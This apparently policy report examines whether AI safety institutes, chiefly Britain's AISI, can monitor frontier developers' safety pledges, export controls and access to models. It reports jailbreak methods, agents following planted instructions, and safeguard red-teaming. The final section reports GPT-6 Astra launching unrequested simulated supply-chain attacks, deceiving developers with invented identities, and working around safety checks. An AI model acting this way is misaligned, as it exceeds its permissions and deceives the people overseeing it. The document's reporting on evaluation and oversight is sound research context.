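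*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) graded 16 companies on a different set of promises, the commitments they had made to the Biden administration from July 2023. The researchers wrote a detailed rubric and awarded points for conduct that companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights, the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

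Those zeros are hard to interpret. A company might have no adequate protection against theft, or it might have good protection that it keeps private to avoid helping thieves. Scoring from public evidence gives a zero in both cases. An institute with some access to the company could tell them apart and publish a simple judgement without revealing the details.

The best-known scorecard is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. For the December 2025 edition, independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, using public documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI each got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems more capable than people.

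The index covers more than the Seoul commitments and includes companies that never agreed to them, such as DeepSeek. Its grades reflect both what a company discloses and the panel's opinion of its plans, so a low grade does not show that the company broke a commitment. A ranking may still put pressure on developers, because a journalist can report a D more easily than a missing clause in a framework. But ranking suits a campaign group better than a government institute, which would have to defend each grade to the company.

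### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model on 25 March 2025, without a model card. In early April, Google told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card about three weeks after the release and a fuller one at the end of April.

In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI UK organised the letter, and the signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne and the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, both members of the House of Lords. They objected that Google had published safety information late and had not made clear whether government bodies took part in the testing.

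Google replied in a statement to *Time* that it was keeping its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models went through rigorous checks, and it named AISI as one of the outside testers of Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also confirmed that AISI had received the model only after the March release.

The two sides disagreed more about what Google had promised than about the facts. In the Seoul text, the signatories affirm that they will publicly report their models' capabilities and limits, and in commitment VII they promise "public transparency" on how they carry out the other commitments. Neither passage sets a deadline, so Google could argue that a card published in April met the promise. The parliamentarians could answer that people were already using the model by then, and that safety information is most useful to users when a model first comes out.

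Commitment I requires a risk assessment before a company deploys a model, even if the company calls the release "experimental," as Google did. But the missing model card is weak evidence that Google broke this commitment, because Google said it had run the tests and nobody outside the company has shown otherwise.

The complaint is stronger under commitment VIII. Google's first card mentioned outside testers without identifying them, and Google named AISI only when *Time* asked. Commitment VIII may not require a separate explanation for each model, so even this is not a clear breach. The timing of AISI's access is a more serious problem under the Bletchley testing statement, in which Google supported government testing before deployment. Google might reply that general availability came in June, after AISI had received the model. Accepting that reply would let a company avoid early testing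 by calling its first public release an experiment.

AISI was one of the few bodies that could have clarified the facts, because it knew when it received the model and which version it was. It could have confirmed both without revealing test results. Its list of posts contains nothing on the dispute. In December 2025, less than four months after the letter, AISI announced that it was expanding its research partnership with Google DeepMind. Nothing suggests that the partnership explains its silence, and AISI had no instruction to comment. But the parliamentarians had to get their answer through a magazine, from the company they were accusing.

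### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the oldest of the safety frameworks, with version 3.0. Earlier versions promised to pause if the company's safeguards were inadequate for a model's capabilities. METR's comparison, which used version 2.2, lists Anthropic among the companies with conditions for halting both development and deployment. Version 3.0 dropped the unconditional promise to pause. *Time*'s report on the change described a narrower promise, under which Anthropic would consider delaying its work if it believed both that it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

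Anthropic's main public argument was that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would carry on and set the pace. It also said that a company that paused would lose much of its ability to study the most capable models, that evaluations often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not put some of the strongest safeguards in place. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

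The criticism in this dispute came mostly from journalists and from researchers who had valued the original pledge, and there was no equivalent of the parliamentarians' letter. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, told *Time* that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He did not accuse Anthropic of breaking the Seoul commitments. AISI's list of posts has no entry on the new policy.

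On a plain reading, the new policy conflicts with commitment IV, which makes no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic knew in May 2024 that it had competitors, including some that had not signed the commitments.

The preamble gives Anthropic a better defence. The signatories wrote that their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to meeting the three outcomes might evolve, provided they published the changes and their reasons. Read literally, this means that only the three broad outcomes are fixed, and the eight commitments are methods a company may revise. Anthropic published and explained its change, so it followed the procedure.

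On that reading, any signatory could abandon commitment IV by announcing that it had done so, and the words "commit not to develop or deploy" would bind a company only for as long as it wanted. It is more sensible to read the text as letting a company change how it sets thresholds or tests models, but not drop the promise to stop. The text does not rule out either reading, and the signatories gave no one the authority to choose between them.

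The new policy allows Anthropic to continue in a situation where commitment IV requires it to stop, but Anthropic would break the commitment only if it reached that situation and carried on. An institute might be able to tell that a model was dangerous and its safeguards weak, but it would not know whether Anthropic's leaders had judged the risk to be above their threshold. It would have even less to compare its results with under a policy with less definite thresholds.

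Anthropic's argument about competition deserves a serious answer, because a promise that handicaps only careful companies may well be a bad one. OpenAI's account of its own pauses is a partial answer, since it shows that a leading developer can stop some of its work for a while and still compete. But those pauses were temporary and followed a serious incident, and they don't show that a company could stop indefinitely while its rivals continued. If Anthropic is right, the remedy is to bind the rivals too, and a national institute that only tests models cannot do that.

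To check the Gemini 2.5 Pro case, a monitor would have needed a few dates, at least one of which AISI already had. The documents relevant to Anthropic's policy were public from the first day, but no one had the standing to interpret them. Neither case required a difficult model test. Both companies are American, so CAISI had a stronger claim than AISI to raise the cases, but checking pledges is not among its tasks.

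### AISI's work on frameworks and standards

In September 2023, before AISI existed, the British technology secretary asked leading AI developers to publish their safety policies, and several did so on 27 October, according to DSIT's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. On the same day the government published a paper on the practices such policies might contain. One was "responsible capability scaling", in which a company would state in advance which risks it was monitoring, whom it would tell if it found them, and at what level of danger it would slow down or pause. Much of this reappeared seven months later in the Seoul commitments.

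The UK government presented *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) as a set of options. The paper explains that publishing the companies' policies would show how the companies were putting their voluntary commitments into practice, so the government was relying on readers to do the checking.

The same attitude was evident at Seoul. Computer Weekly asked DSIT whether voluntary commitments were enough, given the complaints about early access that spring, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024).

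AISI then worked on improving frameworks. In September 2024 it announced an invitation-only conference where companies and researchers would discuss how to design and implement them. It also promoted safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Engineers have long used them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways.

A developer might claim that its model cannot carry out a serious cyber-attack. To support the claim, it would have to show that its tests covered the skills an attacker needs, that its testers got the best performance they could out of the model, and that the results fell below an agreed level. AISI published a template for this kind of "inability" argument in November 2024. In February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, it published papers on how safety cases could help developers carry out the plans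 in their frameworks.

Safety cases would make monitoring easier. A framework describes what a company plans to do with its models in general, while a safety case sets out why the company believes one model is safe. An institute can look for the weakest step in that argument and test it. OpenAI has since introduced safety cases, according to its November 2026 post. It did not credit AISI with the idea, and outsiders cannot examine a safety case that stays inside the company.

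On 22 September 2026, at the United Nations, Prime Minister Andy Burnham committed the United Kingdom to working towards principles and standards for the secure and transparent development of the most capable systems. Three weeks later, AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) explained how the institute would contribute. AISI argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that risks were now appearing earlier, during a model's development. It wanted to work with developers and others on best practice that might later inform formal technical standards, but was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

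AISI's concern with the development stage matters for the commitments because outsiders are least able to check what happens before release. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), published on 2 December, covers one part of that stage. It explains "monitorability", the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence, and how best practice can help. Monitoring here is done by the developer on its own model, which is different from monitoring whether the developer keeps its pledges. But a developer that cannot tell what its model is doing cannot honestly report that the risk is below a threshold.

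Other governments are working on similar guidance. The institutes' international network, whose ten members include the European Union, completed its first best practice document in July 2026, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The document covers how to evaluate models. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* (2026) carried an announcement that the United Kingdom and Canada would work on compatible standards for AI security.

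In the United States, CAISI (under its new name, CAISSI) and two security agencies issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, these include confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government. The notification step is fairly close to something a monitor could use, because if an incident that the company had not reported became public, the government would know that the company had not followed the guidance.

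### Is writing a standard the same as monitoring one?

AISI's guidance could make monitoring possible by supplying the precise rules that the Seoul commitments mostly lack. The promise to assess risks during training "as appropriate", for example, gives an inspector no definite requirement to check. Suppose a future standard required developers to test a model for dangerous capabilities before giving it to more than 100 employees, and to record the date and result. An inspector could check compliance using the test date, the date of wider access and a staff list.

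A good standard would also help others apply the pressure that AISI cannot. A government department could require suppliers to meet it, an auditor could check compliance, and a parliamentary committee could ask a company's executives why they had not followed it.

But a standard would not automatically replace the commitments. Developers agreed to the Seoul text, not to whatever AISI eventually recommends. A company could follow every technical practice in a standard and still release a model that commitment IV required it to hold back. AISI also needs developers' help to write the guidance, since they know most about how their systems work, but they may steer it towards what they already do. If AISI excluded them, it might produce a voluntary standard that they consider unworkable, which would have no effect.

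One way to get from standards to checks is to split the work between two bodies. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) propose that AISI help set the requirements for firms that evaluate AI models, especially models used in critical national infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies testing bodies in other industries, would then approve the firms that met those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledge that this would take AISI beyond its present role as a security research body and would need a political decision.

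The arrangement would spare AISI from judging companies that it also advises, but it would leave open who pays the firms and whether they publish their findings. An accredited firm bound by a developer's confidentiality agreement might see the minutes and test logs that AISI cannot, but still be unable to tell the public about them.

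## Can an institute monitor a developer based in another country?

None of the 20 Seoul signatories has its headquarters in the United Kingdom, so AISI relies on foreign companies for the unreleased models it tests. It also relies on those companies' governments to allow access. Between June and October 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign users' access to two models. It also reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from British testers, then reportedly dropped the request.

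### The export controls of June 2026

AISI had good access at the start of June. According to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the official record of the debate, a minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI was "one of only a handful of organisations" to receive Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their release. Mythos models are unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 is a version for general use, with added safeguards.

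On 12 June, three days after Fable 5's launch, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to "suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by any foreign national". RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, which quotes his letter, notes that the order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because complying any other way would have been hard. One peer told the House of Lords that the company had less than 90 minutes to act.

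The government cited national security and disagreed with Anthropic about a suspected jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models* quotes Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who had been shown the research paper that prompted the order by Anthropic. She said the researchers asked Fable 5 to review some code for security issues, and when it refused, they asked the models to "fix this code" instead. She and other specialists signed an open letter calling for an end to the controls.

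Lutnick gave the order, but its effect on AISI is unclear. British testers are foreign nationals, so the wording covered them. The minister told the Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and that it was not for her to discuss American export decisions. She did not say whether AISI still had the models.

The US government later lifted the controls. ITPro reported that Anthropic had tightened its safeguards and offered American officials expanded early access, in coverage linked from its later article *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

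### Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with relaxed safeguards, and offered it only to approved partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use Mythos to find and fix software flaws. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had declined to give AISI the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations had received it. ITPro described this as the first time AISI had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

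In a letter to MPs that month, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. So Anthropic had not singled out AISI. RUSI notes that in June, by contrast, Anthropic was giving more European organisations access to an earlier Mythos model.

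Anthropic's reason remains unconfirmed. After the June order, it had cause to be careful about foreign users even without a new instruction from Washington. It may also have received a request like the one Politico reported later that month.

At almost the same time, however, the Cabinet Office told ITPro that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release the previous week. The US therefore had no complete ban on British testing in early September. OpenAI had also submitted Astra to the US government's own testing framework, so the British test is compatible with a rule that American officials go first.

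The refusal was more serious than a delay because the launch was restricted, so nobody in Britain could buy Mythos 5.1 and test it as an ordinary customer.

Anthropic probably did not break a summit pledge. Its home government under the Seoul commitments is the United States, and the Bletchley testing statement is unclear about what a developer owes a foreign government. Anthropic could also argue that it had not deployed Mythos 5.1 in Britain. Britain could reply that a cyber-attack launched from one country can do damage in another. That is a good reason to want the test, but the signatories did not promise one on those grounds.

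British ministers said little about the refusal in public. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, about it in the Commons on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to reduce them. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI was still working closely with Anthropic. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described a fear in Britain that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

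MPs were also having trouble reaching AISI itself. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and had waited almost two months for a reply. AISI then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting. Byrne wanted the meeting for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, not because of Mythos 5.1. But a parliamentary committee is one of the few audiences that could act on AISI's findings.

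### The reported request that American tests come first

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American officials had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster. The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

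Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. He names the models as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. He calls this the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model, but his evidence does not establish that, because a government's request does not show how the company responded.

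One reason American officials reportedly gave was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before developers shared the models with partners. The other came from the senior official, who told Politico that "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model".

The security argument has some force. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional group with access increases the risk of a leak before anyone has fixed the flaws. However, British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones, and AISI's testers might find flaws that American testers had missed. The security argument for letting American testers go first is therefore also a reason for them to finish quickly. The second reason, ownership, would apply equally to a model with no dangerous abilities.

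Even a short American review could leave AISI with little time. Suppose a developer finishes a model six weeks before launch and gives the US government the full 30 days that President Trump's June order allows. If the developer then hands the model to AISI immediately, AISI has 12 days before launch, too few for its most thorough tests.

### The reported reversal and the return of testing

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), American developers could now give AISI early access without coming into conflict with the administration. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, so this report also lacked official confirmation.

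The next day the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that AISI was evaluating "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon". The Indian Express points out that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access for AISI. Muncaster (2026) reported in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* that testing had resumed and that the administration had earlier blocked all testing bodies outside the United States. Narayan's remarks do not confirm such a block.

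Gemini 4 Argon is also a Google model, and Politico's report was about OpenAI and Anthropic. Narayan did not list the other models being tested. His statement shows that AISI had at least one of the newest American models by 12 October, but not that it had received Mythos 5.1 or the September models from the other two companies.

Narayan acknowledged the arrangement's limits, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, and attributed this to conversations with the US government.

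### Who controls access?

In June the US government issued a legal order, and a large company obeyed it within hours, whereas the September report describes only a request. But RUSI argues that a company has little leverage to refuse voluntary cooperation when the government has just labelled it a supply-chain risk, as it had Anthropic. After the June order, a developer might treat a White House request as an instruction.

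The developer can also withhold a model. Companies kept models from AISI in 2024 without any known pressure from Washington, and Anthropic may have done the same with Mythos 5.1. AISI therefore needs permission from both the developer and the US government to obtain an unreleased American model. If it does not get access, outsiders may be unable to tell which of them refused. This makes pledges harder to enforce, because a company can blame its government and the government can decline to comment.

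Britain has some influence because developers want AISI's expertise. American officials also have some reason to let AISI test models whose flaws could hurt American users too. The interruption seems to have been short and incomplete. These facts suggest that the United States will often find British testing useful, but they do not give AISI a right to test. AISI now has to consider how Washington, as well as the developer, would react to a critical report.

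### Can the institutes monitor developers for one another?

Each institute could watch the developers in its own country and tell the others what it found. The institutes already have a network that could support this. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union launched it in San Francisco in November 2024. China is not a member, although The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) lists it among the countries that have formed similar institutes.

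The members first called themselves the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They planned to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with less expertise take part. In December 2025 they adopted the name International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the United Kingdom became the network's coordinator. The new name drops "safety" and describes the more technical purpose of improving how governments measure what AI systems do.

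The work has matched that description. Before completing its best practice document in July 2026, the network ran three joint tests:

- In November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They tested its general knowledge, its performance in several languages and its tendency to invent facts. Small differences in how testers set up the same test could change the results.
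- In 2025, Singapore led a test of two openly released models in ten languages, with more than 6,000 prompts. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages and against some kinds of harm than others. AI systems that graded the answers also varied in how well they agreed with human reviewers.
- Later that year, Singapore and the United Kingdom led tests of AI agents, covering leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber-attacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests, and treated the models' scores as less important.

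This is useful preparation for monitoring, because if two institutes get different scores after one gave a model more attempts at a task, the developer can dismiss both. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that AISI publishes methods and findings through Inspect, its open-source testing platform. Another institute can therefore repeat much of AISI's work and check the results.

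But the joint tests did not compare any model with its developer's safety framework, and the members have not asked anyone to check summit pledges on behalf of the others. Such an arrangement could cover most signatories, since 15 of the 20 are based in network member countries: 11 in the United States, two in South Korea, and one each in Canada and France. The other five are the three Chinese companies and the two organisations from the Emirates.

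In a modest version, CAISI could tell the other members whether each American company had shared the information that commitment VII sets aside for home governments, without passing on the contents. France could do the same for Mistral AI. A government that gave a false answer, or none, would at least risk its own reputation.

The United States seems unlikely to play its part in such an arrangement for now. CAISI has instructions to resist foreign regulation, and it no longer publishes its research at home, which makes it a poor source for other countries. Developers might also share less with CAISI if they expected foreign officials to learn what they had shared.

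The EU has another way to get information. RUSI explains that the AI Act gives the EU's AI Office a published legal basis to demand documents and evaluate general-purpose models. Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, suggests combining Europe's enforcement powers with Britain's technical speed. But developers are wary of giving the AI Office access because it is a regulator, and they might become just as wary of AISI if they thought it would pass on what it learned.

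In April, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, described a looser form of cooperation, saying that Britain would work on AI security with countries such as France, Germany and Canada (ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026). These countries can pool staff and money, but they have few frontier developers, so they would still need models from American companies.

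### Chinese signatories and openly released models

The three Chinese signatories, Zhipu.ai, MiniMax and 01.ai, are harder to reach through official channels. CAISI has announced agreements only with American companies. In January 2025 the US government also placed Zhipu on its Entity List, which restricts exports to companies it regards as a security concern. This makes confidential talks about unreleased models difficult to start.

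A tester may not need those talks if the company publishes its model's weights, as Zhipu and MiniMax have done with many of their models. Anyone can then download the model, run it on private computers and train it further to remove its refusals. The tester can take months over the work and publish the results without asking the developer. This is deeper access than American companies usually give AISI. Kyle's 2025 instruction to test models from any country, open or closed, already covers such testing.

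In September 2025, CAISI published an assessment comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were on average 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions that an attacker had planted to divert them from their task. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. CAISI later published a similar evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

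Readers have reason to suspect the results because CAISI is supposed to promote American competitiveness, but other institutes can download the same DeepSeek models and check. They cannot do this when CAISI tests an unreleased American model. A better objection is that the 8 per cent figure shows only that the American models resisted one well-known technique, not that they were safe.

Neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot AI signed the Seoul commitments, so these tests could not reveal a broken summit pledge. The same methods would work on an open model from Zhipu or MiniMax, which did sign. If testers found that such a model gave a beginner serious help towards a biological weapon, they could say it was dangerous. But they could not compare the result with the company's own threshold, because METR found no published safety framework from any of the three Chinese signatories. The failure to publish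 a framework would still be the clearer breach of the commitments.

An institute that tests a model only after its release cannot prevent that release. The developer can withdraw the model from its own website, but it cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded.

The table compares the permission that AISI needs in four situations.

| Model | Whose agreement AISI needs | What AISI can learn |
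|---|---|---|
| Unreleased American model | The developer's and, in practice, the US government's | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, in time for a fix |
| American model for approved partners only, such as Mythos 5.1 | The same two | Nothing first-hand if either refuses |
| American model on public sale | None beyond a customer's, unless the US government restricts foreign users | How the public version behaves with its safeguards in place |
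| Model with openly released weights, from any country | None | Its abilities with and without safeguards, but only after release |

Open models may become a larger part of the problem. RUSI reports that they have narrowed the gap with closed models on cybersecurity benchmarks, although the best closed models still lead in the most demanding work. It also argues that American restrictions could push other countries towards Chinese open models. If that happens, AISI will be able to examine, without asking permission, more of the models that people use, but developers will be less able to fix the problems it finds.

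### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Burnham proposed an international agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact", to a committee of senior MPs. He wants the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to adopt it during Britain's presidency in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four "guardrails":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
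- Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, serving science and medicine and staying out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham was responding to a letter from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, written the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations". They believed, though they were highly uncertain, that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They were particularly concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors with little or no human involvement.

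The second and third guardrails matter most for monitoring. A firm rule that independent experts can check a developer's work would go further than the Seoul commitments. But Downing Street has not said who would choose the experts, what they could see, or what would happen to a company that turned them away. Governments left the same gaps at Bletchley Park and Seoul.

The government promised that AISI would publish details of new international standards for discussion before the G20 meeting that the United States is due to host in Miami in December 2026. AISI's technical primer on monitorability, published two days after Burnham's proposal, covers part of the first guardrail. AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements, so its standards would depend on governments or companies adopting them.

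Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries. That could help governments without their own testers, but AISI cannot share models that developers have lent it in confidence. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion article that otherwise praises AISI, says that AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements.

The G20's leaders will not meet in Britain until November 2027, and Burnham accepted that the world could not wait that long to act. Commentators disagree about how much he can do. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* relays a suggestion in The Guardian that he could mediate between greater powers, as Harold Macmillan did between Kennedy and Khrushchev. It also cites Tom Ough of UnHerd, who thinks Britain would gain leverage by building far more data centres and using open models.

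Others would rely less on persuasion. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, argued in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating in the country. This would use access to its market as leverage, the one thing a country without frontier developers can withhold. A company could respond by leaving, as Anthropic in effect did when it kept Mythos 5.1 inside the United States. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had called in September for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human abilities.

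A treaty would need American support, and Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. Mint reported that he had called fears about AI's risks a hoax. He delayed even his order on voluntary testing. According to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026), he abandoned a planned signing on 21 May because he feared that the draft would "get in the way" of American competitiveness, and he signed a similar text on 2 June.

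His administration has become less hostile to some domestic safety rules. On 9 October his new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which is close to part of Burnham's second guardrail. The reported decision to let AISI resume testing came two days later. But a government can require its own companies to report to its officials and still object to foreign inspectors.

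The G20 works by consensus, so either the United States or China could block a text it disliked. American officials rejected centralised oversight at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 but supported its non-binding declaration. They might therefore accept a compact that states the four guardrails as principles and leaves each government to apply them to its own developers. The United States would still be free to repeat its September request under that compact.

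## Do the institutes' findings change what developers do?

An institute with access to a model can tell the developer about the faults it finds. OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed faults that AISI and CAISI found, in one case within a day. It is much harder to find evidence that an institute's work has made a developer give up something it wanted, such as a launch date.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic fixed in 2025

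Both companies published accounts of their work with the institutes on 12 September 2025. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a separate project with each institute.

CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. Together they could have let a skilled attacker control the systems the agent was using and pose as the user on websites where the user had logged in. CAISI at first thought nobody could exploit the flaws, but it built an attack that worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day. CAISI had early access to the product but carried out its attacks on the released version, so people were already using it with these flaws.

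AISI worked on the safeguards that stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. From May 2025, its testers attacked prototypes, OpenAI strengthened them, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the work continued through both launches that summer. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others to change how it enforced its policies or to retrain its classifiers, the filters that detect harmful content.

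Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the classifiers that protect models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Both institutes attacked several versions, before and after release. Anthropic patched some weaknesses individually, but one attack revealed a more general fault, so it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. When it published the account, Anthropic was still using another recent attack to improve its safeguards.

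The companies chose what to include in these accounts. Neither company lists every fault the institutes reported and what happened to it, so readers cannot tell how many of those faults led to no change. But a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own products, and NIST also credits CAISI's work with concrete security improvements at both companies. According to OpenAI, AISI thought the company's safeguards became substantially stronger during the project.

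The companies might have found some of the faults without the institutes. OpenAI's biological safeguards also went through more than 5,000 hours of testing that did not involve AISI. CAISI's contribution is easier to isolate, because the two flaws in ChatGPT Agent were still there after OpenAI's own checks and the launch.

Both companies attribute much of the success to deep access. They supplied helpful-only models, unreleased safeguards and internal documents, and OpenAI switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. With this access, the institutes found some faults that an ordinary attacker would have struggled to find. The institutes would struggle to find such faults themselves if a company withdrew the access.

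### Have safeguards improved over time?

AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, drawing on two years of evaluations. It found that the best safeguards had become harder to defeat, but its testers still got past the safeguards of every system they examined.

That trend is encouraging, but it does not show how much of the improvement was due to AISI. Developers had their own reasons to strengthen safeguards, including customer pressure and fear of scandal, and they also employed other testers. A better way to measure AISI's influence would be to compare safeguards it helped test with safeguards at the same company that it did not help test.

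Attacks have improved too. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that could defeat the best-defended systems. A developer that fixed every fault AISI reported in 2025 could still have been vulnerable a few months later, so AISI's influence over safeguards depends on repeated access.

### GPT-6 Astra

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. A model at this level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) summarises the tests AISI ran before the release.

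AISI had developed a new test of whether a model would attack outsiders without being asked. Its testers gave Astra a difficult hacking exercise in which previous attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by mistake. They watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Other AI models simulated the internet, and Astra could not reach any real system.

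Astra carried out such attacks in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent. In some runs it invented identities to deceive software developers, or made useful contributions to a project first to gain their trust. When the testers stated more clearly that the internet was off limits, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

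AISI published its own account, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, on 28 September. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the attack rate as 29.2 per cent for Astra and 6.3 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. Astra's rate in the system card is only 12 per cent, so the two figures presumably come from different versions of the test or count different things.

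The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol matters because OpenAI's own tests indicated the opposite. The table shows results for both models. OpenAI's three tests were run at the highest reasoning effort.

| Behaviour tested | Tester | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to get round a safety check that had blocked an action | OpenAI | 0% | 5% |
| Looking for a way round a warning or access restriction | OpenAI | 19% | 64% |
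| Attacking a decoy that was not its assigned target | OpenAI | 0% | 55.4% |
| Completing an unrequested supply-chain attack in simulation | AISI | 29.2% | 6.3% |

The results can all be correct. OpenAI's decoy was part of the test equipment, whereas the targets in AISI's test appeared to be on the open internet. OpenAI penalises cheating and unauthorised actions during training, and Astra may have learned to avoid them in some settings but not in others. Astra is also better at hacking than GPT-5.6 Sol, so greater skill, rather than a greater willingness to attack, could explain part of the increase in completed attacks.

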